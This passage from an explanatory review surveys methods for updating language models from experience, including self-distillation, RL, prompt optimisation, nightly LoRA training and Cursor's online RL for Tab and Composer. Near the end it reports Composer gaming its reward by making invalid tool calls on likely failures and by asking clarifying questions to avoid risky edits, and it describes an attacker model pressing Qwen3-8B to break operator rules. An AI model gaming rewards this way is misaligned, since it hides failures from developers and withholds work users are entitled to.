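However, many of those Wikipedia edits only changed wording or formatting. After the researchers removed such edits and gave partial credit for nearly right answers, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the new ones either. On the last set of changes, GRPO still scored slightly higher than the untrained model (about 0.22 compared with 0.17), but the pairwise SDPO now did about as well as GRPO.

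GRPO did badly when the reward was noisy. The model was tested on reading companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicting whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A price can rise for reasons unrelated to the report, and GRPO then reinforces whichever attempts happened to guess right. GRPO's accuracy fell on both past and future years. SDFT reached about 62% on future years, but with only 50 test reports per year, that is 31 right answers, compared with 25 from guessing.

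A last test used chains of tasks in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised an 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40.0%, but its rate on ten-step chains was only 6.7%.

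### Moving lessons from text into the weights

Some systems learn from the model's own attempts instead of prepared examples. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose only feedback was the text that a game returned after each move. The model played Frozen Lake or Sokoban without knowing the rules and wrote down general lessons from its games. Self-distillation then trained it to play without the lessons in its context as it would with them there. The updated model played again, and the cycle repeated for up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage of games won before and after one such training step.

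| Small open model (game) | No lessons | Lessons in the prompt | Lessons trained into the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Frozen Lake) | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (Sokoban) | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |

The written lessons were essential. Training on raw records of the Sokoban games instead raised the score only to 7.8%. The 1.7-billion-weight model also learned more from its own lessons than from those of a model more than twice its size, possibly because the larger model described strategies the smaller one couldn't carry out.

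The model kept nearly all of its ability to follow instructions, the only skill tested outside the training task. Off-policy training on answers written by the teacher damaged that ability. The method needs no numerical reward, but the games' text feedback showed when a player had reached the goal or fallen into a hole, which is clearer than most users' messages.

Another option is to leave some of the lessons in the prompt. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) introduced Fast-Slow Training, which alternates between GEPA, which improves a set of prompts using written feedback, and RL, which updates the weights using automatic checks. The prompts can hold details of the current task, so less has to be stored in the weights. RL alone needed 1.4 to 3 times as many steps to reach the same score. At equal scores, the model trained with the combined method had moved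 up to 70% less from the base model, measured by KL divergence.

The combined method also preserved plasticity, the ability to learn something new. After RL on mathematics, further RL on HoVer, a fact-checking task, drove the model's accuracy to about 0% within 40 steps, and it stayed there for the rest of the 400-step test. A model first trained with the combined method learned HoVer almost as well as one with no earlier training. When the earlier training was on physics, the difference between the two methods was much smaller, with final scores of 24.2% and 19.9%.

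The researchers ran training continuously for 600 steps, switching tasks every 200 steps from HoVer to predicting the output of code and then to physics. During the code stage, RL alone raised accuracy by 2.6 points, from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combined method raised it by 21.3 points. Prompt optimisation did much better here than in the July comparison, probably because GEPA kept updating the prompts while training also updated the weights.

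The trained model still depends partly on its improved prompts. On HoVer, it scored 21.2% with the improved prompt but only 11.6% with the original. These experiments also relied on answer keys and repeated attempts at each problem, which a deployed model often lacks.

### Updating a model while it works

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that updated a LoRA while Qwen3-8B continued to answer requests. Unlike GRPO, these methods can learn from a single attempt at each request. Qwen3-8B had to obey its operator's rules while an attacker model tried to talk it into breaking them, and an automatic checker scored the result. The test used a stream of 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the attacker adapted as Qwen3-8B improved.

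The table gives success rates in per cent. The loss is the average fall from a group's best score, in points. "Later groups" are those the model had not yet reached.

| Method | Later groups | Loss on earlier groups | Final score, all groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | | | 27.2 |
| Past examples in the prompt | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ (an RL method) | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
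| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The score on later groups is the best evidence of learning, because the final score includes scenarios used in training. SDPO, here in its token-by-token form, was far ahead on later groups. But all the scenarios were of one kind, and the researchers didn't test whether the updates harmed the model's other abilities.

The system saved recent attempts and reused them for several updates. With REINFORCE++, results improved as the maximum age of an attempt rose to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50. At that limit, the older attempts no longer resembled what the current model would write, so training was no longer close to on-policy. Training with SDPO did not collapse at a maximum age of 50.

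### When a polite user teaches the wrong lesson

The checker in this experiment was always right about whether the model had succeeded, but a deployed assistant may have only the user's reaction. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this situation in 127 runs, some lasting a year. In most of them, Qwen3-0.6B attempted 30 WebShop tasks a day. Each night, it trained its LoRA to imitate the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge used something other than the true outcome, the model could also retry failed tasks and learn to prefer the better attempt.

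The average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week when the true outcome was used to judge the model's work. One of these runs continued for a year and ended at 61. When the model judged its own work with the user's comments in view, its score in five year-long runs rose from 15 to 52 by about day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Different LoRA designs didn't prevent the decline.

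The model mostly learned to complete a purchase. It bought something on 19% of test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of training scored by the true outcome. The products it bought matched the requests no better than before.

Kongsilp then used a separate small model to judge the user's reactions. One version of this judge gave full marks to a failed attempt because the user had politely written "thank you so much for trying to help me!" Three of the five runs with this version trained on such mislabeled failures on the first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day.

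A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few of their lessons were wrong by then. They received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for runs that learned from the true outcome, but Kongsilp did not establish whether this scarcity caused the decline.

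A judge that relies on users' reactions can't detect a failure that the user hasn't noticed. In τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, the simulated customers couldn't see the company's database, and they often thanked the agent after it had made the wrong change. As a result, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures. Over 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

The same model's overall score fell from 23% to 13% even when it learned only from true successes. Nearly three quarters of these examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. These results come from three runs with small tests, but they suggest that learning from success can narrow a model to what it already does well.

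The study used simulated users and very small models, and the nightly training did not use GRPO-style RL. Larger models might judge themselves better, but they still couldn't learn from a customer's thanks that the database was wrong.

### Products retrained on their users

Cursor, a code editor with its own AI models, has used RL on real interactions at a much larger scale. (It took the name Grok Build in late 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept or ignore each suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

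0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for making a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when the chance is lower. The company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain was mainly fewer interruptions.

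Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks, and its reward is harder to define. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the new version before release. In a comparison on live users, the updated Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses were 10.3% faster.

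Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. The developers had originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers noticed both problems and changed the reward.

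Tab and Composer are frequently retrained by a central developer and do not update themselves. The company decides what counts as success, combines data from many users, and releases one new version for all of them. The weights stay fixed between releases. By contrast, the model in Kongsilp's WebShop runs trained each night on one simulated user's tasks and ran the next morning with whatever weights resulted. Central retraining gives developers a chance to reject a harmful update, and it can average out noise that would distort the updates of a model trained on only a few lessons a day.

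Frequent updates haven't replaced larger releases. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it on harder tasks in more complex simulated environments.

A model shared by all customers is still unlikely to learn details that matter to only one of them. Cursor's developers say they are exploring versions for particular organisations, which could learn such details if those organisations generate enough feedback.
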